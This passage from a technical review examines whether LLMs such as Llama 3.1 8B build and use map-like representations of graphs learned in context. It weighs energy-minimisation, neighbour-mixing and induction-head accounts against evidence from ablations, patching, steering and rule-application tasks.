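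They support the idea with a theorem about what energy-minimising representations would look like. The theorem concerns patterns that assign one number to each node of a graph. The pattern that gives every node the same number has zero energy but carries no information about the graph. The next two patterns are the one with the lowest energy at right angles to the first, and the one with the lowest energy at right angles to both. On a ring, these two patterns are waves that rise and fall once on the way round, one a quarter of a turn behind the other. Plotting the nodes with these patterns as horizontal and vertical coordinates gives a circle. For a square grid, the corresponding plot is a grid.

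According to the theorem, if a model's representations minimise the energy while keeping at least a set amount of spread in several directions, their first two principal components are exactly these two patterns. Without the condition on spread, the energy would be lowest with all words in one place. The constant pattern is not among the components because PCA subtracts the average.

Park and colleagues used cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, to compare the model's components with the predicted patterns. The values were about 0.95 for the grid, 0.93 to 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for the hexagons. So the map is close to the one that minimal energy would produce, at least on the grid and the ring. The theorem does not rule out that another process could produce the same map.

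The hypothesis may also explain why accuracy rises suddenly. If the model has so far connected the words only into separate clusters, the lowest-energy patterns show which cluster a word belongs to but not the layout within it. A map could appear only once the clusters had joined. In large random graphs, clusters join abruptly as links accumulate, a transition called percolation. The rise in accuracy did come later on larger grids, following a power law, but Park and colleagues call the analogy loose because their graphs were too small to test it properly.

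### How mixing neighbours produces a map

Arditi argues that the map comes from previous-token heads, which copy information from each word to the word after it. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so each occurrence of "math" picks up some information about the neighbour before it. Averaged over many occurrences, the vector for "math" contains "math" itself plus a little of each neighbour.

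These heads are one half of an induction circuit, which retrieves what followed the current word earlier in the prompt. They would therefore be useful to the model even if nothing used the map.

To test the idea, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector of 4,096 numbers. A PCA plot of these vectors showed no grid. Arditi then updated each word's vector once by adding the average of its neighbours' vectors, and the plot showed a clear 4×4 grid.

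A ring of six nodes is small enough to work through by hand. Let e₁ to e₆ be vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, one for each node, and mix each with its two neighbours:

v_i = e_i + ½(e_{i−1} + e_{i+1})

For example, v₁ = (1, ½, 0, 0, 0, ½) and v₂ = (½, 1, ½, 0, 0, 0). Their difference is (½, −½, −½, 0, 0, ½), so their squared distance is 4 × ¼ = 1. The other pairs work the same way.

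| Steps apart on the ring | Number of pairs | Squared distance before mixing | Squared distance after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Before mixing, every node is equally far from every other, so the vectors don't reflect the ring. Afterwards, distance increases with the number of steps between nodes, and the distance correlation over the 15 pairs is 0.94. The total squared distance is 30 in both cases, but the neighbours' share of it falls from 12/30 = 0.4 to 6/30 = 0.2. The lowest possible share on this ring is about 0.167, which occurs when the nodes form a regular hexagon. A single round of mixing therefore achieves most of the possible reduction without any search for low energy.

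Mixing works because it strengthens smooth patterns and weakens jagged ones. Suppose the six nodes alternate between +1 and −1 around the ring. The average of each node's neighbours is the opposite of its own number, so adding the two gives zero. For a wave that goes round the ring once, the neighbours' average is half the node's own value, so mixing multiplies the wave by 1.5. A wave that goes round twice shrinks to half its size. Before mixing, any two of the five directions account for 40% of the spread between nodes. Afterwards, the two waves that go round once account for 90%, and a PCA plot places the nodes on a regular hexagon.

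These are the same two waves that have the lowest energy in the theorem. We would therefore expect falling energy and principal components that match the low-energy patterns under either account, so we can't use these results to tell which account is correct.

Arditi also looked for signs of mixing in Llama itself, by plotting each of the last 200 positions separately instead of averaging them by word. Occurrences of "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the centres of the "plane" and "math" clusters, and occurrences after "egg" lay between "egg" and "math". Disabling the strongest previous-token heads also disrupted the map. The separate plot shows how much the map depends on averaging over positions. An attention head that reads one occurrence of "math" receives that position's vector, which carries a trace of one particular neighbour, rather than the average.

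A small replication by Jack Ransome, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), adds some support. Ransome recovered maps for several new graph shapes and compared the planes in which the grid map lay across repeated runs. The planes were very similar when the same words stayed in the same places but, to Ransome's surprise, barely aligned when those words moved to new places.

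Mixing explains this result, because each axis of the map is a sum of the words' own vectors, weighted by where the words sit. If the model had permanent "row" and "column" directions, the plane would have stayed the same. Without them, the map could be hard for later layers to use, because their parameters are fixed and cannot be set to read axes that differ between prompts. Those layers could still use the map in other ways, for example by measuring how similar two words' vectors are.

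### What mixing leaves unexplained

Arditi's toy model adds a neighbour's whole vector, whereas a real attention head passes on only a small subspace of it and transforms that subspace. If the heads on the six-node ring wrote the neighbours' vectors into a subspace that didn't overlap with the words' own vectors, the squared distances would be 3, 2.5 and 3 for nodes one, two and three steps apart, and the neighbours' share would rise to 0.43. Nodes two steps apart would be closest, because they share a neighbour and adjacent nodes do not.

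Mixing can produce the map only if the trace of "plane" at "math" resembles the model's vector for "plane". Arditi's plot of separate positions suggests that it does, at least in the two dimensions shown.

A bigger problem, which Arditi acknowledges, is that the map appears late. Previous-token heads are active from the start, so the map should be visible much earlier if mixing alone produced it. A larger sample of neighbours does not explain the delay, because Park and colleagues averaged over the last 50 positions whether the prompt had 200 words or 1,400.

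In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) give a fuller account of how the map builds up. In their account, attention heads in layer after layer average over a word's neighbours wherever they occurred earlier in the prompt. Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original study, where Yang formulated the energy-minimisation theory.

The theory treats each layer's attention as a blend of four kinds: attention to the same word, to its neighbours, to all words alike, and to the first token of the prompt, where many heads put attention they have no other use for. The last two kinds add the same vector to every word, so they do not affect the differences between words. Apart from that shared vector, a layer turns the vector z_x for word x into

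z′_x = a z_x + b × (weighted average of z_y over the neighbours y of x)

where a and b are the shares of attention that go to the same word and to its neighbours. This is the mixing formula again, with different weights.

Yang and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the representations converge both along the prompt and through the layers. Along the prompt, the vectors for a word's occurrences approach a common vector. Their distance from it at position k is at most roughly a constant divided by √k, so the bound at word 1,600 is a quarter of the bound at word 100. Through the layers, repeated averaging strengthens smooth patterns relative to jagged ones. On the six-node ring, a second round of mixing would raise the first two components' share of the spread from 90% to 99% and lower the neighbours' share of squared distance from 0.2 to 0.171.

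This gives a reason to expect the map to sharpen as the prompt gets longer, but not to expect it to appear abruptly. The main theorem describes the limit of an infinitely long prompt and infinitely many layers, so it does not predict how many words a 32-layer model needs to form the map.

The theory does account for two other observations. The first is that the energy falls but never reaches zero, although a model minimising energy could easily reach zero by giving every word the same vector. The second is that Llama's overall energy, scaled for the size of the vectors, fell from layer to layer while the energy in the two smoothest patterns rose. Yang and colleagues, who reported this, conclude that falling energy is a result of the averaging, not its cause.

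The other observation is that the edges of the grid are squashed. A random walk visits an inner word about twice as often as a corner word, and Park and colleagues had already suggested that this causes the squashing. Yang and colleagues explain that attention gives more weight to neighbours that occur more often, as if the links to them were stronger. They calculated the map from the graph with its links reweighted in this way, and it closely matched the map in Llama after about 2,400 words, including the squashed edges.

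Yang and colleagues assume this pattern of attention rather than derive it, which is the weak point of the theory. As evidence for the pattern, they report that over 72% of Llama's attention goes to the same word, a neighbour or the first token. But that figure includes attention to the first token, which mixes nothing. It also includes previous-token heads, since the previous word is always a neighbour. These heads put nearly all their attention on that one word, whereas the theory requires a head to divide its attention among a word's neighbours in proportion to how often they occur.

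The two accounts therefore differ about single occurrences of a word. If Yang and colleagues are right, late occurrences of "math" should look much the same whatever came before them. In Arditi's plot, which covers the last 200 of 1,400 words, late occurrences still separate by the previous word. Llama may well contain both kinds of head, and if so, neither account describes the whole process.

Yang and colleagues also tested a prediction of their theory by making 1% of the steps in the walk jump to a random word. With enough context, the model's predictions included no such jumps. This is a weak test, because a model that only counted transitions would pass it too. In a 2,000-word walk, each of the 16 words appears about 125 times, and only one or two of the steps away from it would be random.

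Kowalyshyn and colleagues see evidence of a process that goes beyond local copying. They placed the same 16 words on both a grid and a ring and built prompts from 100-word stretches of walks on each. When grid and ring stretches were equally common, both maps appeared in the activations, in orthogonal subspaces. They argue that a circuit that only accumulated local transitions would have blended the maps into one.

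Plain mixing could still bring out both maps, in largely separate directions. For the smoothest wave around the 16-word ring, the average over a word's ring neighbours is 0.92 times the word's own value, and the average over its grid neighbours is close to zero if the two layouts are unrelated. When half the neighbours come from each graph, one round of mixing multiplies this wave by about 1.46. The smoothest patterns on the grid grow similarly, while patterns that are smooth on neither graph hardly grow.

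A hidden grid is a stricter test of whether the model is simply recalling transitions it has seen. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 27B walks on a 4×4 grid in which each node stood for four words of similar meaning, such as four animals or four foods. At each step the model saw one of the node's four words, chosen at random. The researchers left certain word-to-word transitions out of the prompt and then tested the model on them. After about 2,000 words, the model scored words from neighbouring nodes higher than other words even for these unseen transitions, though the difference was smaller than for transitions it had seen.

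An induction circuit that recalls only exact word pairs could not do this, but one that also matches words of similar meaning could. After seeing "dog bread", it might predict "bread" after "cat". The model learned in training that dogs and cats are similar, so it could make this prediction without inferring the grid. Repeating the test with four unrelated words at each node would remove this shortcut.

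## Does the model use the word map to predict the next word?

Graph tracing is the easiest task for testing whether the model uses the word map, because the model only has to continue the walk that produced the map. In Lepori and colleagues' terms, the question is whether the map is deployable for graph tracing itself. Park and colleagues think it is, at least in part. Arditi argues that attention heads solve the task by retrieving earlier word pairs, and that the map is a by-product of how the heads work. Researchers have tested whether the model uses the map by removing attention heads, moving words across the map, deleting the map's directions and copying activations between prompts.

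### How an induction circuit traces a graph

Suppose the pair "apple bird" occurs early in a walk, and the walk later returns to "apple". When the model first reads "bird", a previous-token head copies information about "apple" into the residual stream there, alongside the information about "bird" itself. When "apple" comes up again, an induction head attends mostly to positions that hold this copied information about "apple". It copies the word at those positions, "bird", into the stream at the current position, which raises the score for "bird". Arditi took this circuit and the method for finding its heads from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022).

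Suppose "apple" has appeared ten times, followed six times by "bird" and four times by "house". An induction head that attends equally to all ten successors will weight the two words in a ratio of 6 to 4. Both are neighbours of "apple", because consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours. If the model turned that ratio into probabilities of 60% and 40%, its accuracy would be 100%, since accuracy here is the total probability on neighbours. The circuit needs no information about where a word lies on the grid or which words are two steps apart.

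A model could score well with an even simpler strategy, always predicting the word just before the current one. Links on the graph run in both directions, so that word is always a valid continuation, and the strategy would be perfectly accurate from the second word on. Llama 3.1 8B clearly doesn't rely on this alone, since its accuracy starts low. But because the strategy would work, high accuracy on graph tracing is not in itself evidence of a map.

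Park and colleagues rejected copying as an explanation because Llama's accuracy did not match their curves for perfect copying after one or two examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the task with other models and uses similar curves, but only to mark when copying becomes possible. On honeycomb graphs of 48 to 286 words, Llama's accuracy was generally below both curves. Park and colleagues take this as a hint of a different process, but unreliable copying would also produce it.

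Hosseini and colleagues tried to separate copying from knowledge of the graph in Gemma 2 27B. They gave it walks on a 6×6 grid of words and inserted a new five-word walk near the end. In one condition, the same five words had also appeared once near the start. The earlier appearance changed the scores of valid neighbours by only 0.1 standard deviations, so they conclude that the model does not rely solely on copying.

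The result rules out a model that needs the whole five-word string to have appeared before, but an induction circuit needs only word pairs. A 6×6 grid has 60 links, or 120 transitions counting both directions, so a walk of 1,024 words contains each transition about eight times on average. One more occurrence should therefore make little difference to an induction circuit.

### Removing the attention heads

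If Llama uses induction circuits to predict the next word in a walk on the graph, removing the heads in those circuits should make its predictions worse. To find the heads, Arditi gave Llama 32 random tokens followed by the same 32. In the second half, an induction head attends 31 positions back, to the token that came after the current token's first appearance. A previous-token head attends one position back in both halves. Arditi scored all 1,024 of Llama's heads for both patterns, then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero while Llama processed walks on the 4×4 grid.

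| Heads removed | Accuracy with a long context |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

The random heads came from outside both top-32 lists. Both kinds of head in the circuit clearly matter far more than other heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for synthetic sequences with a nested structure. When every induction head was set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance performance, while a model with 3 billion stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

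Arditi also plotted the word map after each kind of removal. The map was still there without the top 32 induction heads, but it lost its grid shape without the top 32 previous-token heads.

The first of these results shows that having a map is not enough for accurate prediction. Llama's map was intact, but its accuracy still fell by more than half. The model may still use the map, since the induction heads might be the components that read it. If so, removing them would leave the map in place but make the predictions less accurate, as Arditi found.

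Removing the previous-token heads eliminates the map, but this also doesn't show whether the model uses the map to predict the next word. Induction heads need the traces those heads supply to find the right positions, so accuracy would fall whether or not anything used the map.

On Arditi's account, an induction head uses the trace of "apple" at "bird" to find the right position. Averaged over many occurrences, the same trace also pulls the vectors of neighbouring words together into a map. The model therefore uses the traces that produce the map. Arditi calls the map a "by-product" only in the sense of denying that the resulting arrangement of 16 words plays any further part.

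The ablations leave some accuracy unexplained. Without the top 32 induction heads, Llama still reached an accuracy of about 0.40, twice what it would get by spreading its probability evenly over the words. Its accuracy also kept rising as the walk went on, whereas it levelled off without the top 32 previous-token heads. Weaker induction heads that weren't ablated could explain the remaining accuracy, as could a second mechanism. The ablations support the claim that induction circuits are responsible for most of the model's performance, but not the claim in the conference abstract of Arditi's article that they can "fully" explain it.

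### Moving a word across the map

Park and colleagues had already run a more direct test in an appendix to the original study. They moved the activation of the prompt's last word to another word's place on the map and checked whether the model then predicted the other word's neighbours.

Let h be the activation of the last word, m the average activation of the target word over the last 200 positions, and p₁ and p₂ the first two principal components, each of length 1. The edit is

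h′ = h + (p₁ · (m − h)) p₁ + (p₂ · (m − h)) p₂

If the last word is at (−3, 2) on the map and the target is at (4, −1), the edit adds 7p₁ − 3p₂. It doesn't change the part of h at right angles to the map. Park and colleagues made such an edit for every possible target in each of 1,000 prompts. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target.

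| Edit | Ring | Grid | Hexagons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 17 | 7 |
| Random vector | 17 | 16 | 6 |
| Two components | 61 | 57 | 30 |
| Three components | 77 | 68 | 42 |

The rate without an edit is above zero because two words can share a neighbour. Editing two components roughly tripled the rate on the ring and the grid and quadrupled it on the hexagons. The average probability on the target's neighbours also rose. On the grid, it rose from 0.16 to 0.55 with two components edited and to 0.65 with three. On the ring, it rose from 0.20 to 0.60 with two and to 0.76 with three.

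The published hexagon figures appear to contain an error. In them, a neighbour of the target is among the model's top three predictions in only 32% of cases, but the neighbours' combined probability averages 0.69. A word in a honeycomb has at most three neighbours, so when none of them is in the top three, their combined probability is at most 0.5. The average could therefore be at most 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. The two columns were probably swapped, in which case the probability rose from 0.05 to 0.32 with two components and to 0.46 with three.

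These are large effects for a change in two or three directions out of 4,096. Park and colleagues still call the method "rather rudimentary" and conclude that the components have some causal role in the predictions but do not fully explain them.

A harder problem is what the edit changes. The six-node ring used earlier to illustrate mixing shows this well. There, each word's vector was its own direction plus half of each neighbour's, which gave

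v₁ = (1, ½, 0, 0, 0, ½)

v₄ = (0, 0, ½, 1, ½, 0)

Moving word 1 to the place of word 4, on the opposite side of the ring, adds (−1, −½, ½, 1, ½, −½) to v₁. The result is exactly v₄, so an edit meant to change the word's position has turned word 1 into word 4.

A model that doesn't use the map would now treat the current word as word 4. Any induction head in a later layer would attend to positions that contain information about word 4 and copy the words there, which are word 4's neighbours. The test would then succeed even though no part of the model had used a position on the map.

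An edit made after the induction heads have run has a different problem, because the activation by then contains the predicted next words as well as the current one. On a graph whose links run both ways, the words that can follow a given word are the same as those that can precede it. A vector combining a word with its predicted successors therefore has the same form as one combining a word with traces of its predecessors, and would produce the same kind of map. Moving a word across such a map would change the prediction directly.

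Predictions cannot be the only source of the map in Llama, because the map remained after the removal of the top induction heads. Predictions may still make up part of the map in late layers. Park and colleagues describe the edit for a general layer ℓ without naming the layer they used, so it is hard to tell which of these two problems is more serious.

On larger graphs, two components capture only part of the difference between words, so the edit is an incomplete swap. This may be why a third component helped. If the edit works by making one word more like another, each extra component should bring it closer. A third component should add little if later layers use only a word's place on the flat grid, because two coordinates are enough to specify that place.

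A useful control would be to move the word's representation the same distance towards the target along components unrelated to the layout, such as those that alternate between neighbouring words. If this also made the model predict the target's neighbours, the effect would not be specific to the map's directions.

### Deleting the map

Ransome removed the map instead of moving a word within it. The map's directions vary a little from one walk to another, even when the words and their places stay the same. Ransome therefore took the top two principal components from each of ten walks and ran PCA again on all twenty. Three directions accounted for 93.3% of the variation, and Ransome removed the subspace they span.

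On ten new prompts of 1,500 words with the same layout, Llama's accuracy was 89.4%. Removing the three directions lowered it to 69.5%, while accuracy was 89.7% after removing a random three-dimensional subspace. The model was evidently using something in the map's subspace, though it still predicted fairly well without it.

Ransome then also removed the top 32 "copy heads". Accuracy was 28% with only the heads removed and 20% with the subspace removed too, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. The losses also added up when Ransome removed the subspace and only the top two heads. Ransome concludes that the map accounts for a significant part, but not all, of these heads' contribution to the task.

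Arditi found that the map survived the removal of induction heads but was disrupted by the removal of previous-token heads. The article wrongly says that removing induction heads destroyed the map as well as performance. Ransome's "copy heads" appear to be previous-token heads, since Ransome's figures closely match Arditi's for those heads (55% in both without the top two, and 28% in Ransome and about 30% in Arditi without the top 32).

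In the combined experiment, removing the top 32 previous-token heads should have left little of the map. Deleting the map's subspace still eliminated nearly all of the remaining above-chance accuracy. Some trace of the map may have survived, but a simpler possibility is that the subspace contains something else the model needs.

One candidate is the identity of the words. If mixing produces the map, each of its axes is a weighted sum of the words' vectors. Deleting those axes then removes part of what distinguishes "apple" from "bird", whether or not a map has formed. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 16 words' vectors are equal in length and at right angles to one another. Any three directions within the space they span contain on average 3/16, or about 19%, of the squared length of a word's vector, compared with about 0.07% for three random directions in the full 4,096-dimensional space.

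The random subspace is a very weak control because removing it barely changes the words' representations. A fairer control would delete three directions that lie within the space spanned by the 16 words' representations but do not reflect the grid. If accuracy again fell to about 70%, the loss would come from making the words harder to tell apart. If it stayed near 90%, Ransome's result would be much stronger evidence that the map matters.

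The fact that the losses add up is not strong evidence of separate mechanisms either, because both kinds of damage could affect the same induction circuit. Removing some heads weakens the recall of earlier pairs, and blurring the words makes it harder for the remaining heads to find the right pairs, so doing both could lower accuracy further than doing one.

Ransome's experiment could also underestimate the role of the map. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, point out that removing so few directions with a single projection may leave information about the graph elsewhere in the activations, which later layers can use to restore what was removed. They therefore repeat the removal in their own experiments on a related task, as in amnesic probing. The 69.5% that Llama still achieved does not prove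 that it can trace the graph without a map, because some of the map may have remained.

### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that Llama both recalls transitions and infers the graph. Their evidence includes the two maps that appeared in the activations when prompts mixed stretches of grid and ring walks.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also argue from behaviour alone. They fitted curves to Llama's accuracy, with a term that lets the model start by giving complicated graphs a lower probability. They measured complexity by the number of bits needed to list a graph's links, which is 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. The best fit had a positive penalty for complexity, and Llama needed less context for the ring than for the grid. They argue that induction heads would learn both graphs in the same way, without favouring the simpler one.

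But induction heads would get more evidence for each ring transition than for each grid transition. Counting both directions, the ring has 32 possible transitions and the grid has 48, so in walks of the same length each ring transition occurs about one and a half times as often. If copying improves with repetition, a model that copies would therefore pick up the ring sooner. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that Llama took longer to follow the grid as the share of ring stretches grew. Copying would produce this too, since a prompt with more ring stretches has fewer grid transitions to copy and more competing ones from the ring.

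Their evidence from the activations is mixed too. The ring became clearer on the plot as the context grew, but their measure of Dirichlet energy rose slightly. They treat low energy as a sign that the model has taken in the graph, so it should have fallen. The measure therefore doesn't support their claim that the geometry and the change in behaviour "move together".

They then used activation patching on 200 pairs of 1,400-word prompts. In each pair, one prompt was a walk on the grid and the other a walk on the ring, and both ended in the same word. When the grid prompt was the clean one, they ran the ring prompt and replaced the activation at its last position with the one from the grid prompt. They measured how far this shifted the model's predictions towards the last word's grid neighbours, using the average logit of those neighbours minus that of its ring neighbours.

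| Layer | Patch effect | Score for held-out neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.8 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.0 |

The effect of nearly 1 at layer 30 is unsurprising, because an activation so late in the network probably contains an almost finished prediction. The effect at layer 16 is more informative, because half of the network has yet to run. But any induction heads in the earlier layers would already have copied words from the clean prompt into that activation, so the patch would also transfer a list of recalled neighbours.

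The held-out scores in the last column are meant to address this objection. They cover only neighbours on the clean graph whose link to the last word never appeared in the corrupt prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues found that the patch raised these scores too in late layers. They take this as evidence that the model isn't simply repeating transitions it has seen.

"Held-out" refers only to the corrupt prompt. If the link between "apple" and "bird" is missing from the ring walk, it may well be present in the grid walk that supplies the patched activation. In a grid walk of 1,400 words, each of the 48 transitions occurs about 29 times on average. An induction circuit would have had many chances to recall "bird" after "apple" in the clean run, and the patch could carry the result across. To rule this out, the transition would have to be missing from both prompts.

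Kowalyshyn and colleagues also steered the model with a single vector. They took the average activation at the end of 1,000 grid prompts, subtracted the average for 1,000 ring prompts, and added the difference to the last position of new ring prompts. Multiplied by five, this vector recovered an average of 0.449 of the contrast between the two graphs across layers 20 to 28. A random vector of the same length recovered 0.019, and a vector computed from shuffled grid and ring labels recovered −0.006. Subtracting the vector pushed the model the other way.

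The controls are good and show that the vector's direction matters, but the strength is a concern. Adding the vector once, which is equivalent to adding the typical difference between a grid prompt and a ring prompt, recovered only 0.087 of the contrast. The headline figure comes from adding five times as much, which may push the activation outside its normal range.

It is also unclear what the vector represents. It is the same whatever the last word is, so it cannot by itself specify that word's neighbours. It might signal that the prompt comes from a grid, as Kowalyshyn and colleagues suggest. But if the words kept their places from prompt to prompt, part of it could reflect how often each word occurs, because a grid walk visits inner words more often than corner words, while a ring walk visits all words equally. Inner words also have more neighbours on the grid, so a vector that only raised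 their scores would shift the contrast slightly towards the grid. Kowalyshyn and colleagues found held-out neighbours much harder to move by steering than by patching.

### By-product, partial cause or two mechanisms

Park and colleagues changed Llama's predictions by moving activations along the map's directions, and Ransome lowered its accuracy by deleting those directions. These results make it hard to maintain the strictest version of Arditi's view, that nothing in the directions affects the next word. Both results are consistent with a milder version. The directions contain the words' identities and, in late layers, perhaps parts of the prediction. The model needs that information, but the arrangement of the words into a grid could still be a by-product.

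Ransome interprets the map as a partial cause, which previous-token heads help to create and which then accounts for some of their contribution to the task. This is the most direct interpretation of the 20-point loss in accuracy, and it may be right. Testing it would require an edit that disturbs the arrangement while leaving each word as easy to recognise as before. Nobody has made such an edit yet, so the loss is equally good evidence that the model needs to tell the words apart.

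Kowalyshyn and colleagues suggest that the model uses recall and inference of the graph in parallel. If it infers the graph, it should be able to predict transitions it has never seen. Their held-out test does not establish this, because the clean prompt could contain the held-out transitions. The closest evidence comes from the hidden-grid test by Hosseini and colleagues, in which Gemma 2 27B favoured valid transitions missing from the prompt. However, recall that extends to similar words could also explain that result. Hosseini and colleagues also ran no interventions, so even if the model inferred the grid, the result would not show that it used the map to do so.

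The milder by-product view is therefore the best supported at present. Induction circuits, which researchers knew of long before this dispute, account for most of Llama's accuracy, and recalled pairs or blurred words can explain the results of every intervention on the map so far. This is a judgement about simplicity, since no experiment has ruled out that the arrangement itself affects the model's predictions.

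One experiment could come close to settling whether the model uses the map. The walk would cover a grid of unrelated words but never cross one link, such as the one between "egg" and "sand", in either direction. An induction circuit that recalls exact pairs would then have no earlier example from which to predict "sand" after "egg". The two words should still lie fairly close together on the map because of the links around them. If the model gave "sand" more probability than other words equally far from "egg" along the remaining links, it would be doing something beyond recalling pairs. If deleting the map's directions then removed that extra probability but left predictions of familiar transitions mostly intact, that would be good evidence that the model uses the map.

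## Does the model use the word map when the task changes?

A model that uses the word map to continue a walk may be unable to use it for anything else. Lepori and colleagues tested this by asking models to predict the next word after a short interruption and to apply a rule about positions on the graph. Open-weight models did badly at both tasks, and Lepori and colleagues conclude that the map is "largely inert". The models clearly failed, but neither experiment intervened on the map, so the failures alone don't establish that it is inert.

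### Predicting the next word after an interruption

Chat models read a conversation as a series of turns, with special tokens marking where each begins and ends. In the prefilled condition, Lepori and colleagues put the walk at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue from there. In the instruction condition, they put the walk in the user's message, along with an instruction to write an answer label and then the next word.

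Suppose the walk ends with "toy ink city", and the neighbours of "city" are "ink" and "air". Either is a correct answer in both conditions. In the prefilled condition, the model has to answer straight after "city". In the instruction condition, the tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's, followed by the answer label, come between "city" and the answer. The idea came from a 2024 study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who found that models predict words less well when the prompt makes them delay the prediction.

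Lepori and colleagues tested Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. They arranged the words in lines of 16 and 25 and in 4×4 and 5×5 grids. The prompts listed random pairs of neighbours for the lines and walks for the grids. For each model and graph, they chose the context length at which the map was clearest, which ranged from 100 to 1,600. They ran the test with 1,000 random assignments of words to places.

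The models reliably predicted a valid word in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition. Lepori and colleagues show these accuracies in a bar chart, without exact figures. The map was about equally good in both conditions and, if anything, slightly better in the instruction condition, so a failure to form the map doesn't explain why the models struggled there.

Too little context could also explain some of the models' difficulty, though they still struggled when Lepori and colleagues raised the context length to 1,500 for every model and graph. Accurate prediction sometimes needs more context than the map does. In the instruction condition, OLMo's map of the 4×4 grid was clearest after 250 words, when each of the 48 possible transitions had occurred only about five times.

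These controls do not show that the model's failure was a failure to use the map. In the prefilled condition, an induction circuit can account for most of the model's performance, because the model predicts its next output from "city", where an induction head can retrieve the words that followed "city" earlier. In the instruction condition, the model predicts its next output from the answer label. An induction head there would retrieve what followed the label earlier, but the label's only earlier occurrence is in the instructions.

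To answer correctly by recalling pairs, the model would have to either find the last word of the walk and look up what followed it earlier, or carry the recalled words forward from "city" to the label. The interruption could easily disrupt either process, so a model with no map could show the same gap between the two conditions.

On a grid, the model could even answer correctly by repeating "ink", the word before "city". Models struggled anyway, which suggests that they had trouble using any information about the walk after the interruption, including information that does not depend on a map. A useful control would be to ask, after the same interruption, for a word that had followed "city" earlier in the text. If models also failed at that, the problem would be recall.

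### Applying a rule to positions on the graph

Lepori and colleagues designed the adaptive world modeling task to be harder to solve by recall. The prompt contains a walk on a graph followed by rule examples, which are pairs of words that show a move on the graph. The model has to make the same move from a new word.

For example, a 3×3 grid, smaller than the ones in the experiment, might have "city", "ink", "toy" in the top row, "air", "baby", "zoo" in the middle row, and "wing", "cat", "jam" in the bottom row. The prompt gives a long walk on this grid, ending with "toy ink city air". It then gives two examples of a rule, in which the input "ink" has the output "cat" and the input "toy" has the output "jam". Finally, it gives the input "city" and leaves the output blank. The rule is to move two steps down, so the answer is "wing".

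This is easy with a map. The arrow from "ink" to "cat" is the same as the arrow from "toy" to "jam", and following it from "city" leads to "wing". The walk never goes directly from "city" to "wing", so recalling a single pair isn't enough.

Finding the answer from the links alone is possible but takes more steps. Three words are two links away from "city": "toy", "baby" and "wing". The inputs "city" and "ink" are neighbours, so their outputs should be too. This rules out "toy", which is not a neighbour of "cat". There is only one shortest route from "ink" to "cat", through "baby", but there are two from "city" to "baby". This rules out "baby" and leaves "wing".

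The experiment used the same four models and four graphs, again with 1,000 word assignments for each setting. Every graph had a one-step rule and a two-step rule, and the 5×5 grid also had a rule of two steps down and one across. Most prompts contained ten rule examples. The two-step prompts on the 4×4 grid had six, because only eight pairs of words on that grid fit the rule.

A model can do fairly well on the one-step rules by guessing at random among the input's neighbours, because the answer is always one of them. On the 4×4 grid, 12 words have another word below them. Each of these has two, three or four neighbours, and a random choice among its neighbours is right a third of the time on average. The table gives this baseline for each graph, as Lepori and colleagues calculated it. The last column gives the equivalent baseline for the two-step rule, where the guess is a random choice among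 the words two steps away.

| Graph | One-step rule, random neighbour | Two-step rule, random word two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 16-word line | 53.3% | 57.1% |
| 25-word line | 52.1% | 54.3% |
| 4×4 grid | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 5×5 grid | 31.2% | 21.0% |

The models performed poorly in all settings, though Lepori and colleagues single out the 4×4 grid as a partial exception, where models reached about 40% on both the one-step and two-step rules.

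An accuracy of 40% is only slightly better than guessing. In the two-step prompts on the 4×4 grid, the six rule examples use 12 of the 16 words, and the new input is a thirteenth. No word appears in two pairs, so the answer must be one of the three remaining words. Matsutani and colleagues, who use the same design in their version of the task, point out that guessing among these three gives an accuracy of 33.3%.

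For the one-step rule, a model could score well above 40% by guessing only among the input's neighbours that have not yet appeared as outputs. With ten rule examples and a random input, this strategy would be right about 59% of the time on the 4×4 grid. It requires only recalling links and ruling out used outputs. The models did worse than this, so their failure is not specific to using the map.

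### What the controls rule out

A model could fail at adaptive world modeling because it cannot work out the rule. To check this, Lepori and colleagues kept the rule examples but replaced the walk with a list of every word's coordinates, such as 0 0 for "city". Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models scored above 75% on the one-step and two-step rules on the 4×4 grid. The models can therefore understand the format of the task and learn a rule about positions from examples.

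But written coordinates also make the rule easier to find. If "ink" is at 0 1 and "cat" is at 2 1, the model only has to detect that the first number goes up by two. To learn the rule from a map in its activations, it would have to compare the differences between several pairs of vectors, and the directions of those differences change whenever the words change places. The control shows that the models can learn the rule from numbers, which doesn't mean they could learn it from a map, even if they were reading the map.

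Lepori and colleagues also considered whether the models might not be connecting the rule examples to the walk. Before the final input, they gave three demonstrations, each with a 500-word walk on a 5×5 grid and three rule examples. Performance was still poor, but every demonstration used the same words in the same places. Matsutani and colleagues later got better results with demonstrations that rearranged the words each time.

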